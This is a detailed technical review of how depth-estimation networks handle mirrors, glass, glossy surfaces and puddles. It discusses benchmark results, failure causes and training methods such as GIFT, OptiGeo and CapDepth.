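LayeredDepth has 1,500 real photographs and scores the depth order of points instead of their distances. *SeeGroup* correctly ordered 70.09% of sets of four points, up from 61.34% for the previous best method. A random guess would be right about once in 24 tries. On pairs of points, the two methods were practically equal, at 82.62% and 82.56%. *SeeGroup* sometimes invents extra layers, for example by splitting the back of a bottle in two.

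Most depth networks give only one distance per pixel, even where both glass and the background behind it are visible. To test which surface that distance describes, *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 3,161 photographs containing glass, with two points marked in each. Annotators recorded which point was nearer on the glass and which was nearer in the background. The answers differed in 1,378 photographs, as happens when a glass wall recedes to the right but the furniture behind it is closer on the right. In those photographs, the point a network places nearer shows whether it estimated the depth of the glass or the background.

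| Network | Followed the glass (%) |
|---|---|
| Depth Anything Large | 4.8 |
| DPT | 10.2 |
| ZoeDepth | 12.0 |
| UniDepthV2 Large | 27.3 |
| Marigold | 39.6 |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 65.3 |
| Depth Pro | 67.6 |

In all other cases, the network's order matched the background. Depth Anything's order almost always matched the background, while its successor's matched the glass about two-thirds of the time. When the glass and the background had the same order, both networks were right on more than 96% of pairs, so they differed mainly in which surface their order matched.

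Xu and colleagues attribute the choice of surface to training data. An ultrasound sensor measures the distance to the glass, LiDAR may pass through it, and a rendering program records whichever surface its developers chose. The metric-depth versions of Depth Anything V2 fit this explanation. The large indoor version followed the glass on 69.6% of the pairs, and the large outdoor version on 36.2%.

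ZoeDepth usually outputs the depth of the background behind glass, but Booster counts only the depth of the glass as correct. Some of ZoeDepth's low contest score on transparent pixels may therefore reflect a different convention rather than poorer scene understanding. This difference does not explain its errors on mirrors.

Some networks appear to retain information about both surfaces. Xu and colleagues replaced each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value, which removes smooth shading and keeps edges and fine detail. Given these filtered images, Depth Anything V2 Large switched to the background on 84.1% of the conflicting pairs. Its two outputs together gave both orders correctly on 52.2% of them, which no single depth map can do. The filter had little effect on the original Depth Anything's choice of surface, and it failed on textured glass. It also does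 not show which output belongs to the glass; the researchers used their labelled data to decide that. The test covers only the order of one pair of points per photograph and does not include mirrors.

### Are reflections behind the failures?

A network's error near a mirror is easy to blame on the reflection. Ali and colleagues tested whether a program could make that diagnosis reliably. Their program found connected regions where the smallest Depth Anything V2 model failed delta-1 and assigned each a likely cause, such as an object boundary, a thin object, a lack of texture or a reflection. It based the reflection label on three measurements:

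- the share of missing sensor readings nearby
- whether the network's depth was nearer or farther than the measured depth
- how strong the colours were

AUROC measures how well the labels match annotations of mirrors, windows and other reflective objects. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reflective region receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reflective one, so 0.5 is chance. The labels' AUROC was 0.83 on NYU and 0.82 on iBims-1, a set of laser-scanned rooms. On Hypersim, a set of rendered rooms, it was 0.39, worse than chance.

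Hypersim's scenes are rendered, so they have no missing readings, and the program labelled none of their 3,279 failure regions as reflections. On iBims-1, the share of missing readings alone scored 0.83, slightly more than the full label. The program had apparently learned to detect places where depth sensors fail. In real rooms these places often coincide with mirrors and windows, which made the diagnosis look better than it was.

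The second measurement may be affected by the problem Tan and colleagues found. The program was more likely to choose "reflection" when the network's depth was nearer than the sensor's. If a sensor records 5 m at a mirror 3 m away and the network correctly outputs 3 m, the comparison counts the network as wrong. Ali and colleagues note that some of these failures may be errors in the measured depth.

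Reflections may still increase errors despite the weak label. On NYU, pixels on annotated reflective surfaces failed 10.6 times as often as other annotated pixels, though some of that may again come from the sensor. Hypersim avoids this problem because its depth comes from the 3D model. When Ali and colleagues removed the layer of the rendered images that contains reflections and highlights, depth errors fell more in regions where that layer had been brighter. The correlation was modest, at −0.26, but the network and the true depth stayed the same, so this test gives better evidence than the label does that reflections increase errors.

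### Depth maps as an input for other models

False depth at a mirror can also mislead a model that uses the depth map to make decisions. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA-Bench, which tests this with vision-language models. It has 1,011 photographs with depth maps, from 525 scenes, and 14,140 questions about them. The scenes include flat and convex mirrors, car mirrors, glass, water and screens. Yin and colleagues excluded images filled by a reflection, because even people couldn't tell those from a direct view.

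Some questions ask whether an object is real or reflected, or where a reflected object is in the actual room. Others are about what to do, such as whether moving in a certain direction risks a collision. The researchers gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same questions with different inputs.

| Input | Collision risk, correct (%) | Reachability, correct (%) | All tasks, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
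| Photograph | 52.6 | 57.2 | 30.3 |
| Photograph and depth map | 36.0 | 61.4 | 29.6 |
| Photograph with the mirror marked | 45.7 | 62.1 | 31.3 |
| Photograph and depth map, mirror marked | 38.3 | 56.0 | 30.4 |

Adding the depth map reduced accuracy on collision risk almost to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model trusted false distances. If a mirrored wall is 1 m ahead but the depth map shows 4 m of open floor there, the path looks clear.

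The drop is large, but few questions test collision risk. The published averages imply about 175 of the 14,140, so the model gave about 29 fewer correct answers. Marking the mirror also lowered the score when there was no depth map, so false distances cannot explain every change in the table. The depth map helped slightly on reachability questions, which ask whether the camera could get to an object.

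People who answered a sample of the questions scored 90.7% overall with depth maps and 85.0% without. On collision risk, they scored 91.5% with the maps and 90.2% without.

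## Training networks to find the surface of a mirror

Most remedies for mirrors change what a network learns from, because the usual training data is unreliable there. Tan and colleagues found that depth cameras can record the distance of the reflected room instead of the glass. Training on video or stereo pairs needs no depth camera, but it also rewards the network for predicting the reflected room's distance.

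### Why redrawing one view from another fails

In training without depth labels, a program uses the network's depth map D to redraw a target photograph I_t with colours copied from a second photograph I_s. Shi, Dikov and colleagues (2023), in *3D Distillation*, write the loss as

L = ℓ(I_t, warp(I_s, T, K, D))

where T is the camera's movement between the photographs and K contains its focal length and image centre. The function ℓ compares the redrawn image with the real one:

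ℓ(a, b) = 0.425·(1 − SSIM(a, b)) + 0.15·|a − b|

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 when they are identical.

The mirror in the earlier example is 3 m away, and the virtual image of a lamp is at 5 m. Between two photographs taken 12 cm apart with f = 1,000 pixels, the lamp's reflection shifts by 24 pixels. If the network outputs the correct 3 m, the program copies the colour from 40 pixels away, which is 16 pixels from the lamp's reflection and may be on a reflected wall. If the lamp's brightness is 0.9 and the wall's is 0.2, the second term alone adds 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 to the loss. If the network outputs 5 m, the program copies the lamp's colour and the loss is zero, so training pushes the estimate away from the mirror's true depth.

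More footage doesn't help a network find the surface of a flat mirror, because the virtual image of a fixed lamp stays at one point in space wherever the camera goes. The image therefore shifts between any two views exactly as a real lamp at that point would.

Glossy surfaces cause a smaller version of the error. The reflection of a ceiling lamp in a polished table shifts as a distant object would, so the network predicts a hole in the table, which researchers call the black-hole effect. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), which introduced the widely used method Monodepth2, listed reflective regions among its failures. *Depth360* (2021), a method for robots with 360-degree cameras, added losses based on the robot's footprint and path to correct the depth of shiny floors.

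Some applications need the distance to the reflected objects rather than to the mirror's surface. *EfficientDepth* (2025), a network for drawing a scene from new viewpoints, is meant to predict this distance so that reflections shift correctly when the viewpoint changes. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Water Scenes via Specular Reflection Prior* (2024) uses a reflection in water as a second view of the scene, so a single photograph can supply the training signal. The method needs a clear reflection and a smooth surface.

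### Taking labels from better views

Shi and colleagues started from the fact that a highlight moves across a table as the camera moves. Each patch of the table is therefore free of the highlight in some frames, and in those frames the network usually gets the patch's depth right.

Shi and colleagues first trained a network by reconstruction and ran it on every training video. A program then fused the depth maps of each room into one 3D model. The false points of a highlight lie below the table top, so when the program projects the model back into each frame, the correctly placed surface hides them. Because fusing many frames blurs fine detail, the projected depth did not replace every label. The researchers trained three different networks and used the projected depth only where the standard deviation of their outputs was at least 0.4 m. Elsewhere, they used the original depth map.

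They tested the method on validation images from ScanNet, the indoor dataset, using 439 with visible reflections and 1,012 without. With the Monodepth2 architecture, the full method reduced the mean relative error (AbsRel) on reflective images from 20.6% to 15.6%. Retraining the network on its own depth maps, without the 3D model, reduced it only to 19.2%. On images without reflections, the full method reduced the error from 16.9% to 15.9%, and retraining alone reduced it to 16.1%. The 3D model therefore helped mainly with reflections and did not increase the error on other images.

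Shi and colleagues state that the method does not handle mirrors. A mirror shows a reflection from every viewpoint, so there are no reflection-free frames to draw on. If every depth map shows a room behind the wall, fusing them produces a model of that room.

### Detecting highlights during training

In *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Robust to Reflective Surface Leveraged by Triplet Mining*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 3D model with a test on pairs of frames. Their program redraws each frame from the other's viewpoint and calculates two errors. E₊ is the difference between the redrawn target view and the real target frame, which share a viewpoint. E₋ is the difference between the two redrawn images, which have different viewpoints. On an ordinary textured surface, E₋ is large because each detail appears in a different place in each image. The reflection of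 a distant lamp hardly shifts between the images, so E₋ is small there.

The program marks a pixel as reflective if E₋ exceeds E₊ by no more than a margin δ. The loss for those pixels is

max(0, E₊ − E₋ + δ)

and for all others it is E₊, as usual. If a false depth lowers both errors equally, the loss on a marked pixel doesn't change, so the network gains nothing from it.

On the reflective validation images, this reduced Monodepth2's error from 20.6% to 16.6%. Choi and colleagues then trained a student network on the new network's output at marked pixels and the original network's output elsewhere. This reduced the error to 15.1%, slightly better than 3D Distillation. With MonoViT, a stronger architecture, 3D Distillation did slightly better, with an error of 12.6% against 13.0%. The main advantage is shorter training time, which was 27.3 hours for the student and 14.1 for the loss alone,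 compared with 95.5 for 3D Distillation.

Marking the pixels helps preserve accuracy on ordinary scenes. When Choi and colleagues applied the new loss to every pixel, MonoViT's error on images without reflections rose from 14.0% to 16.8%, compared with 14.1% when they applied it only to the marked pixels.

On Booster, the benchmark of coated mirrors and glass, the student version of Monodepth2 still had an error of 41.9%, down from 52.0%. The researchers neither trained the networks on Booster nor rescaled their output, so some of this error is probably in the overall scale. Choi and colleagues say the method can't handle transparent or mirror objects. In *Intrinsic Image Decomposition for Robust Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Reflective Surfaces* (2025), the same group instead located reflections by separating a surface's own colour from the light on it, and excluded those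 areas from the depth loss.

### Painting over the glass

Training a network on wall mirrors requires depth labels that don't depend on the reflection. Costanzino, Zama Ramirez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces*, made such labels by editing the training photographs. They masked each mirror or glass object, painted over it and ran an existing depth network on the edited image. Without the reflection, the network has to infer the depth from the surroundings, and it tends to output a surface that fits them. That depth map becomes the label for the original photograph. After training on these pairs, the network no longer needs objects to be masked or painted over.

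Painting over objects in the training images requires masks that mark where they are, and the paint can hide an object's shape. A patch of uniform colour works better for a flat mirror than for a wine glass, because it hides the glass's curved sides.

An entry called colab in the *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth* paints over mirrors and glass in the test photograph. One network makes a rough mask, a second refines it, a third step fills the masked area, and Depth Pro estimates the depth of the edited image. If the method misses a mirror, the reflection stays in the image that Depth Pro receives.

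### Rendered images with exact depth

Rendered images come with the correct depth of the glass and need no painting. In 2024, the teacher network for Depth Anything V2 was trained only on such images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Ambiguity*, tested the original Depth Anything and V2 on 228 Booster photographs. On mirrors and glass, the original's error was 11.1% and V2's was 5.2%. The network of Costanzino and colleagues, trained specifically for these materials, had an error of 6.0% on them and 5.0% over the whole image, where V2's was 3.5%. By 2024, a general network had overtaken the specialised one, though the specialised one was a year older and had a weaker starting point.

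Accuracy on ordinary scenes suffered little after the switch to renders. *OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average error on five standard benchmarks fell from 8.23% to 6.95% between the two generations, although it rose from 3.82% to 4.16% on the indoor photographs of NYUv2. Other things besides the training data also changed, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the renders.

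Renders have since become standard training material, and the methods published in the summer of 2026 add something to networks of this kind.

### Captions that describe the layout

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published CapDepth, which gives the network a written description along with the photograph. A vision-language model with 78 billion parameters writes the description in sentences of a fixed form, each stating where one object is relative to another. One example places a water bottle to the right of and in front of a mirror. The descriptions average 45 words.

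The depth network is a converted image generator. An added module weights each word of the input text by its relevance to depth, so "behind" counts for more than "the". The weighted text adjusts the image features while the network computes the depth map. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on about 116,000 rendered frames.

On Booster's mirrors and glass, CapDepth's error was 3.9%, a quarter lower than Depth Anything V2's 5.2%. The researchers' tests with other texts show that the captions account for only part of this improvement.

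| Text given to the network | Error on mirrors and glass (%) |
|---|---|
| No sentences | 4.32 |
| One sentence | 4.07 |
| Two sentences | 3.97 |
| Three or more sentences | 3.96 |
| Full caption with about half the relations reversed | 4.4 |
| Free description, not in the fixed form | 4.9 |

Without captions, the network was 0.9 points better than Depth Anything V2, and full captions added another 0.4. Reversing half the relations in the captions, such as writing "behind" for "in front of", cancelled the 0.4-point gain but did little further damage. The network evidently uses captions as a weak hint, so a wrong one does limited harm, but a correct one can give only limited help when the photograph is misleading.

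Using captions also means relying partly on another model to recognize mirrors. If the vision-language model mistakes a mirror for an opening, it may write that a reflected chair is behind the table, and the depth network then receives the same error from both the image and the caption. The experiment with reversed relations changed captions at random, so it doesn't test caption errors that agree with the misleading image.

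On ordinary scenes, CapDepth's error was 5.1% on NYUv2 and 8.2% on KITTI, compared with 5.5% and 9.9% for Marigold, which is built on the same kind of image generator. Zhang and colleagues did not include Depth Anything V2 in that comparison. The depth network has 930 million parameters, not counting the caption writer, and takes 342 milliseconds per image. A caption writer with one billion parameters gave almost the same result on mirrors and glass, 4.1%, so the largest caption writer isn't essential.

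### GIFT: changing the reflection and keeping the mirror still

*GIFT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) bases its training on the fact that a mirror stays in place when its reflection changes. If someone carries a chair past the mirror, the depth predicted for the mirror's surface should stay the same.

They fixed a camera to a tripod and photographed mirrors and transparent objects repeatedly. Between photographs they changed what the mirror reflected or what stood behind the glass. This gave 353 training groups with 3,268 photographs, and they outlined the mirror or glass object in each one by hand. They never used a depth sensor, although their camera has one.

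The first part of the loss is the average difference between the depth maps of a group inside the outline:

L_T = average over all pairs (i, j) of |dᵢ − dⱼ|

Suppose the mirror is 3 m away, and the same pixel shows the reflection of a lamp 2 m from the glass in one photograph and of a chair 1 m from the glass in another. A network that outputs the depths of the virtual images gives 5 m and 4 m, a difference of 1 m. If it outputs the mirror's depth, 3 m, both times, the difference is zero. But the difference is also zero if the network outputs 4.5 m both times, or the same depth for every pixel of every photograph, so agreement between the photographs isn't enough to determine the mirror's depth.

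The second part of the loss therefore keeps the depth outside the outline close to that of the original, frozen network. When Fan and colleagues left it out, the error outside the mirrors grew uncontrollably. This part holds the frame and wall in place, and GIFT relies on the network's existing tendency to join surfaces to put the mirror between them. Nguyen and colleagues' repair for street paintings is similar, but they fitted planes to the surroundings to position the picture, while GIFT has no term for fitting planes.

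Training changes only small LoRA adapters and the network's output layers. For Depth Anything V2, 50 passes through the data take just under four hours on one consumer graphics card. The table shows errors on Booster after fitting one scale and one shift per image. Fan and colleagues used Booster only for testing.

| Network | Mirrors and glass, before (%) | Mirrors and glass, after (%) | Whole image, before (%) | Whole image, after (%) |
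|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 7.98 | 5.27 | 3.73 | 3.67 |
| VGGT | 7.40 | 6.25 | 2.87 | 2.57 |
| Metric3D v2 Giant | 6.41 | 6.36 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Depth Anything 3 Giant | 5.27 | not adapted | 2.34 | not adapted |
| MoGe-2 Large | 3.87 | not adapted | 2.11 | not adapted |

Depth Anything V2 gained most, with a third less error on mirrors and glass. Metric3D v2 hardly changed there, and by root-mean-square error it got 5% worse. MoGe-2 did better than every adapted network without any special training for mirrors, so someone choosing a network today would gain more from switching to MoGe-2 than from repairing Depth Anything V2. Fan and colleagues did not apply GIFT to MoGe-2. (The 7.98% for Depth Anything V2 also differs from the 5.2% that Zhang and colleagues found on the same number of Booster images, so scores from the two studies can't be ranked against each other.)

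In a separate test of how to weight the two parts of the loss, the adapted Depth Anything V2 with equal weights has a root-mean-square error of 246 mm on Booster's mirrors and glass. This doesn't fit the main results, where the error is 100 mm before adaptation and 62 mm after. Fan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also built a test set of 41 groups. For each, they covered the mirror or glass with matt spray or frosted film and photographed it again. The reference is the original network's depth map of the covered version, so the test measures whether a network treats a shiny surface as it would a dull one, but not whether the distance is correct. Depth Anything V2's relative error on mirrors and glass fell from 7.4% to 4.8%. Over the whole image, its root-mean-square error rose by 19% but its relative error fell, so the effect outside the mirror is unclear.

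Fan and colleagues report no scores on standard benchmarks such as NYUv2 or KITTI. They show example images after 10,000 and 20,000 training steps, in which the surfaces become smoother as training continues, and they warn that too much training may erase real detail. The main results come from 17,650 steps, near the upper end of that range.

### OptiGeo: replacing faulty sensor labels

Also in August 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that repairing a network after training is too late. False sensor readings at glass look valid, so ordinary filters keep them and the network learns them. Their method, OptiGeo, removes the faulty readings before the main training starts.

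The first step is to train a large teacher network only on rendered images, as with Depth Anything V2. For each real photograph, a program scales and shifts the teacher's depth map to fit the sensor readings. It then drops the 10% of readings that disagree most with the adjusted map, fits the map again to the rest, and uses the whole resulting map as the label.

Suppose the sensor has ten readings in a room: three at 1 m, three at 2 m, three at 3 m, and one on a glass door that is 2 m away but reads 6 m. If the teacher's map is right everywhere, the first fit keeps its scale but shifts the whole room back by 0.4 m because of the bad reading. The nine good readings then differ from the shifted map by 0.4 m, and the door reading differs by 3.6 m. The program drops the door reading, and the second fit is exact.

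Liu and colleagues also rendered about 7,000 new frames. Some show indoor tables with three to six cups and as many wine glasses, which are rare in other datasets. The full training set has about 9 million frames. The final network has 30 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Depth Anything V2 Large.

On ClearGrasp, a set of photographs of transparent objects, OptiGeo's error was 1.9%, the same as for MoGe-2 and Metric3D v2, models more than ten times its size. In a smaller experiment that tested the label correction separately, the error was 2.74% with the original sensor labels, 2.53% with the teacher's map fitted to all readings, and 2.24% with the map fitted after dropping the worst tenth of the readings.

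Chance may explain much of the improvement from the last step, dropping 10% of the readings. When Liu and colleagues tried other proportions on the same test images, dropping 5%, 20% or 30% gave errors between 2.51% and 2.54%, practically the same as dropping none, and dropping 15% gave 2.72%. A real benefit would probably not disappear at both 5% and 15%. By contrast, replacing the sensor labels with the teacher's map helped in nearly every version.

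OptiGeo is still accurate on ordinary scenes for its size. Its average error on the five standard benchmarks was 6.74%, slightly lower than the 6.95% of Depth Anything V2 Large. OptiGeo's lead comes from Sintel, an animated film, and DIODE; the older, larger network was more accurate on NYUv2, ETH3D and iBims-1. In the smaller experiment, correcting the labels barely changed the average error on ordinary benchmarks.

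Liu and colleagues also put a version of OptiGeo that estimates depth in metres on a four-legged robot and had it walk past transparent obstacles that were not on its map. In three scenes with 20 attempts each, the robot reached its goal without a collision 47 times out of 60, compared with 6 times when it used its RealSense depth camera. This is a large practical gain, but the camera is known to fail on glass, and the researchers did not test another recent depth network, which might have done as well as OptiGeo.

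None of these scores covers mirrors. The benchmarks contain cups, glasses and other transparent objects, and the robot's obstacles were transparent too. The added renders include clean depth for reflective objects, which may improve depth estimates for mirrors, but Liu and colleagues don't measure this.

### Frames, context and bare mirrors

A clean mirror that fills the photograph poses the same problem as a print held in front of the lens. A real room seen through an opening could produce the same image, so no training can make the answer certain. A network can use the mirror's surroundings, when they are visible, or clues in the reflection such as reversed writing, an object that appears twice, or the camera itself.

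Several of the methods are designed to rely on the mirror's surroundings. Costanzino and colleagues paint over the mirror, so only its frame, the wall and the furniture can indicate its depth, and labels made this way still improved results on Booster. GIFT varies the reflection within each group while keeping the correct answer the same, so training discourages the network from using the reflection and leaves it to rely on the parts that don't change. A caption can mention "the mirror" only if a model has already recognised one.

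This is indirect evidence, because a method can benefit from a frame without needing one. A direct test would be to crop the frame and wall out of the photograph, as Nguyen and colleagues did with street paintings, and check whether the estimate changes from the depth of the glass to that of the reflected room. Fan, Zhang, Liu and their colleagues don't report such a test. Fan's and Zhang's teams also give one combined score for mirrors and glass, without separating large from small or framed from frameless. In Fan and colleagues' Booster test, that score comes from 188 photographs of 32 scenes.

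The limited evidence on large surfaces concerns glass and is mixed. In photographs of a glass door taken from the side and the front, OptiGeo output one continuous flat surface where a RealSense camera recorded gaps and background. But Liu and colleagues say it may fail on large glass doors and windows, where there is little texture or recognisable context. Large mirrors are also a problem for their label correction, which drops the worst tenth of the sensor's readings. If a mirror covers 30% of a training image and the sensor measures the distance to the reflected room across all of it, most of the false readings stay in the fit.

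A network that relies on frames could also make the opposite mistake and predict a surface across a real opening. A serving hatch, like a wall mirror, has a rectangular border with a room visible inside it. GIFT's second loss term gives some protection by penalizing departures from the original network's depth at any doorway outside the outlines. But every outlined area in the training set is a real surface, so training never requires the network to distinguish a mirror from a hatch of the same shape whose contents also change.

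## Puddles and wet roads

A puddle acts like a mirror lying on the ground, but it has no frame, and its irregular edge often fades into wet asphalt. A car's camera views it at a shallow angle, where water reflects strongly. The puddle also appears in the lower part of the image, where a network can estimate the distance to the road from a point's vertical position.

### The pit in the road

Suppose a camera 1.5 m above a level road is pointed at a puddle 10 m away, and a building stands across the end of the street, 40 m from the camera. The line of sight drops 1.5 m over the 10 m to the water. It reflects upward at the same slope, so it rises 4.5 m over the remaining 30 m and meets the façade at that height. If the line continued straight through the water, it would be 4.5 m below road level at 40 m, and the virtual image of that part of the façade lies there.

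With f = 1,000 pixels, this point on the puddle is 150 pixels below the horizon and its correct depth is 10 m. A network that estimates the depth of the reflected façade instead of the water surface outputs 40 m, so the puddle appears as a hole in the road. The error grows closer to the car. The water 5 m ahead reflects the façade at a height of 10.5 m. If the building is lower than that, the water reflects the sky, which has no finite distance.

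Adding a second camera produces the same error, measuring the depth of the reflection instead of the water's surface, because only the reflection has clear detail to match. With the example cameras 12 cm apart, the water has a disparity of 12 pixels and the reflection a disparity of 3, so matching the reflection makes the surface seem four times as far away. *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects* (2019) describes this error for clear reflections in water and windows. Training a depth model on video also rewards it for predicting the reflection's depth.

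The puddle's height in the frame, however, indicates the correct depth. The ground-contact formula gives 1,000 × 1.5/150 = 10 m, whatever the water reflects. A network that relies on this cue isn't misled by a puddle if it treats the water as road, although a painted street does mislead it. The size and texture of the reflected building suggest a pit instead. A dark reflection could also make a network detect an obstacle that isn't there, since MonoDepth treated dark edges on the road as the bottoms of objects.

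How visible the reflection is depends on the angle. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, give the standard formulas for the share of light that smooth water reflects. With θ as the angle between the ray and the vertical, and n = 1.33 for water, they can be written as

R_h = ((cos θ − √(n² − sin² θ))/(cos θ + √(n² − sin² θ)))²

R_v = ((n²·cos θ − √(n² − sin² θ))/(n²·cos θ + √(n² − sin² θ)))²

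R_h applies to light that vibrates horizontally, and R_v applies to light that vibrates in the vertical plane containing the ray. The table shows the results for a camera 1.5 m above the water.

| Distance to the water | Pixels below the horizon | R_h | R_v | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 500 | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 m | 150 | 51% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 m | 50 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

A puddle viewed from straight above reflects only 2% of the light that hits it. The ground under a clear, nearby puddle can therefore be brighter than the reflection. A distant puddle, seen at a shallower angle, shows mostly reflection but covers few pixels. Wind and raindrops roughen the surface and blur the reflection.

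### What tests in rain measure

Researchers usually test wet roads under the broader category of rain. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (Gasperini, Morbitzer et al., 2023) divided the driving dataset nuScenes into clear days, rainy days and nights, and *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) used the same division. The table shows the mean relative error (AbsRel) of networks that estimate depth from one photograph at a time.

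| Network | Clear day (%) | Rainy day (%) | Night (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, trained on clear days | 13.7 | 17.3 | 28.3 |
| Monodepth2, trained on all conditions | 14.8 | 41.1 | 233.3 |
| Gasperini and colleagues' method | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 12.4 | 13.3 | 17.9 |

Adding rainy and night-time video to Monodepth2's training made it much worse in both conditions, especially at night, because the reconstruction loss depends on matching points between frames. Reflections on wet roads may have contributed, but so may noise, headlights and poor visibility.

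Gasperini and colleagues avoided this by using an image generator to turn clear photographs into rainy and night-time ones. They then trained a student network on the altered photographs, using the original network's depth maps for the clear ones as labels. Where the generator adds a reflection to the road, the label still gives the depth of the dry road. The method is similar to painting over mirrors, but it adds the misleading appearance instead of removing it.

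The LiDAR readings used as true depth in these tests are doubtful on wet roads. Gasperini and colleagues found that LiDAR gives false distances in rain, and that AdaBins, a network trained on those readings, learned to estimate the road wrongly. They warn that even a perfect depth map would not get a perfect score against such readings. When they trained AdaBins on generated rain images with clear-weather labels, its error fell from 17.3% to 15.6% on rainy days. It also fell from 13.8% to 12.1% on clear days, so better handling of wet roads can't explain all of the gain.

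The direction of the errors doesn't identify their cause either. Yan and colleagues found that a network trained on synthetic bad weather placed more of the scene far away in real rain, and they suspected that blur made near objects look distant. In one of their examples, the network placed a blurred car too far away. But a reflection in the road would also make the estimated distance too large.

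Wet roads may partly explain why two networks made larger errors in rain than in fog, which also hides detail but generally leaves less water on the road. On 500 rainy and 500 foggy photographs from DrivingStereo, a dataset neither network had trained on, Yan and colleagues' network had errors of 17.1% in rain and 12.8% in fog, and Gasperini and colleagues' network had errors of 18.2% in rain and 12.6% in fog. However, the two sets show different scenes, and rain also puts spray in the air and drops on the windscreen.

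Wet roads cause visible errors in stereo matching too. *RobuSTereo* (2025) shows 3D reconstructions from rainy DrivingStereo images in which other methods produce large artefacts on the wet ground. Training on the paper's own data reduced these artefacts, which the paper attributes to mirror-like reflection. Its examples don't measure how much of the total error the reflections cause.

Research on robust depth estimation still groups these effects together. *OpenDepth* (2026), which adapts an image-editing model to estimate depth in difficult conditions, cites benchmarks where accuracy drops severely in bad weather and poor light. A model's average score over such conditions can improve while its errors at puddles stay the same.

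### Tests that come closer to the water itself

Very few studies measure depth errors on puddles separately. The closest substitute is *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Water Scenes via Specular Reflection Prior*, in which Lu and Chen tested networks on 651 rendered images of larger bodies of water. Because the images are rendered, the exact depth of the water surface is known. Lu and Chen scored each network with and without the reflected area.

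| Network | Whole image, error (%) | Without the reflected area, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| LapPy | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| AdaBins | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| NeWCRFs | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| Lu and Chen's method | 12.1 | 13.6 |

Including the water raised the error of all seven existing networks tested, four of which are in the table. These averages understate the error on the water. If water covered a third of the pixels, for example, LapPy's error there would be about 28%. The networks date from 2022 or earlier and the images come from three virtual environments, so the figures are weak evidence of how current networks would perform on a wet street.

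The evidence on newer networks consists mainly of examples. *PVDepth* (2026), a network for 360-degree video published in November, gave plausible depth on calm water but treated strong reflections as real structures. Four other recent depth models gave invalid or implausible output on the same scene. *PVDepth* was trained only on simulated outdoor scenes, and its developers think a lack of reflections in that data probably caused the error. Zama Ramirez and colleagues also found that some entries to their 2025 contest had trouble with water surfaces.

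Results on mirrors give some reason to expect certain networks to do better on puddles. In examples that include a mirrored table, *EfficientDepth* shows Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro following the reflective surface, while the original Depth Anything followed the reflected objects. But a puddle lacks a table's clear edge and legs, so success on a table may not carry over.

A better experiment would change only the water. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rain Beyond Streaks* for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on. They added rain streaks with fog to the same street photographs, then reflections on the wet ground, then puddles. Reflections caused the largest drop in accuracy compared with rain streaks alone, and puddles reduced it slightly further. Depth networks may respond differently, but the experiment shows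 that reflections can reduce a vision model's accuracy more than falling rain does.

Their images would need more accurate reflections for a depth test. The program flips the whole photograph about one line, at the far end of the visible ground, but water reflects each object about the line where that object meets the ground. In the example street, which ends 40 m away, the reflected roof of a 1.5 m tall car parked 15 m away should appear 200 pixels below the horizon. Flipping about the end of the street puts it 75 pixels below.

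*Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) took the opposite approach, using an image-completion program to remove reflections from photographs of water. The comparison confirmed that reflections worsen obstacle detection; detectors sometimes report a reflected object as a real one. The same comparison with photographs of puddles would show how much of a depth map's error comes from the reflection.

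Reflective surfaces can also create false pits on dry ground. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a walking robot whose depth sensors made such large errors on a reflective metal floor that a trench appeared in its terrain map. The robot used active sensors or stereo rather than a single-image network, but a false trench from either would pose the same problem for path planning.

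### Finding the water

One defence is to detect water first and treat depth estimates there as unreliable. The detector has to work on roads it wasn't trained on. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) tested this on camera images of flooded roads at five places around Brisbane, scoring the overlap between predicted and actual water as a percentage of the area covered by either.

A network with a component designed to find reflections scored 86.9% at Mount Cotton, its training site, but between 6.9% and 31.1% at the other four places. V-Flood, a model for urban flooding, scored from 19.4% to 43.4%. Water at a distance was hard to find, although a car needs the most warning there. Shadows and uneven road surfaces caused false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

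The older training data is limited. Puddle-1000 has 985 photographs, 357 of them of ordinary roads and 628 of off-road scenes, according to *AGSENet* (2024), and Malone and colleagues report that it is no longer accessible. *AGSENet* added artificial fog to these photographs, and *ABCDWaveNet* (2025) added a version with low light as well. The fog program requires the distance to everything in the scene, which *AGSENet* estimated with a monocular depth network. If that network mistook a puddle for a pit, the program would draw too much fog over it, and a detector could learn to find puddles by the extra fog.

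A depth program may only need to recognise a wet road as road, because it could then apply a flat-road correction to the whole surface without outlining each puddle. Two segmentation networks got better at recognising road in real rain when Tijink and colleagues made 30% of the training images rainy. The overlap score for road rose by 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other.

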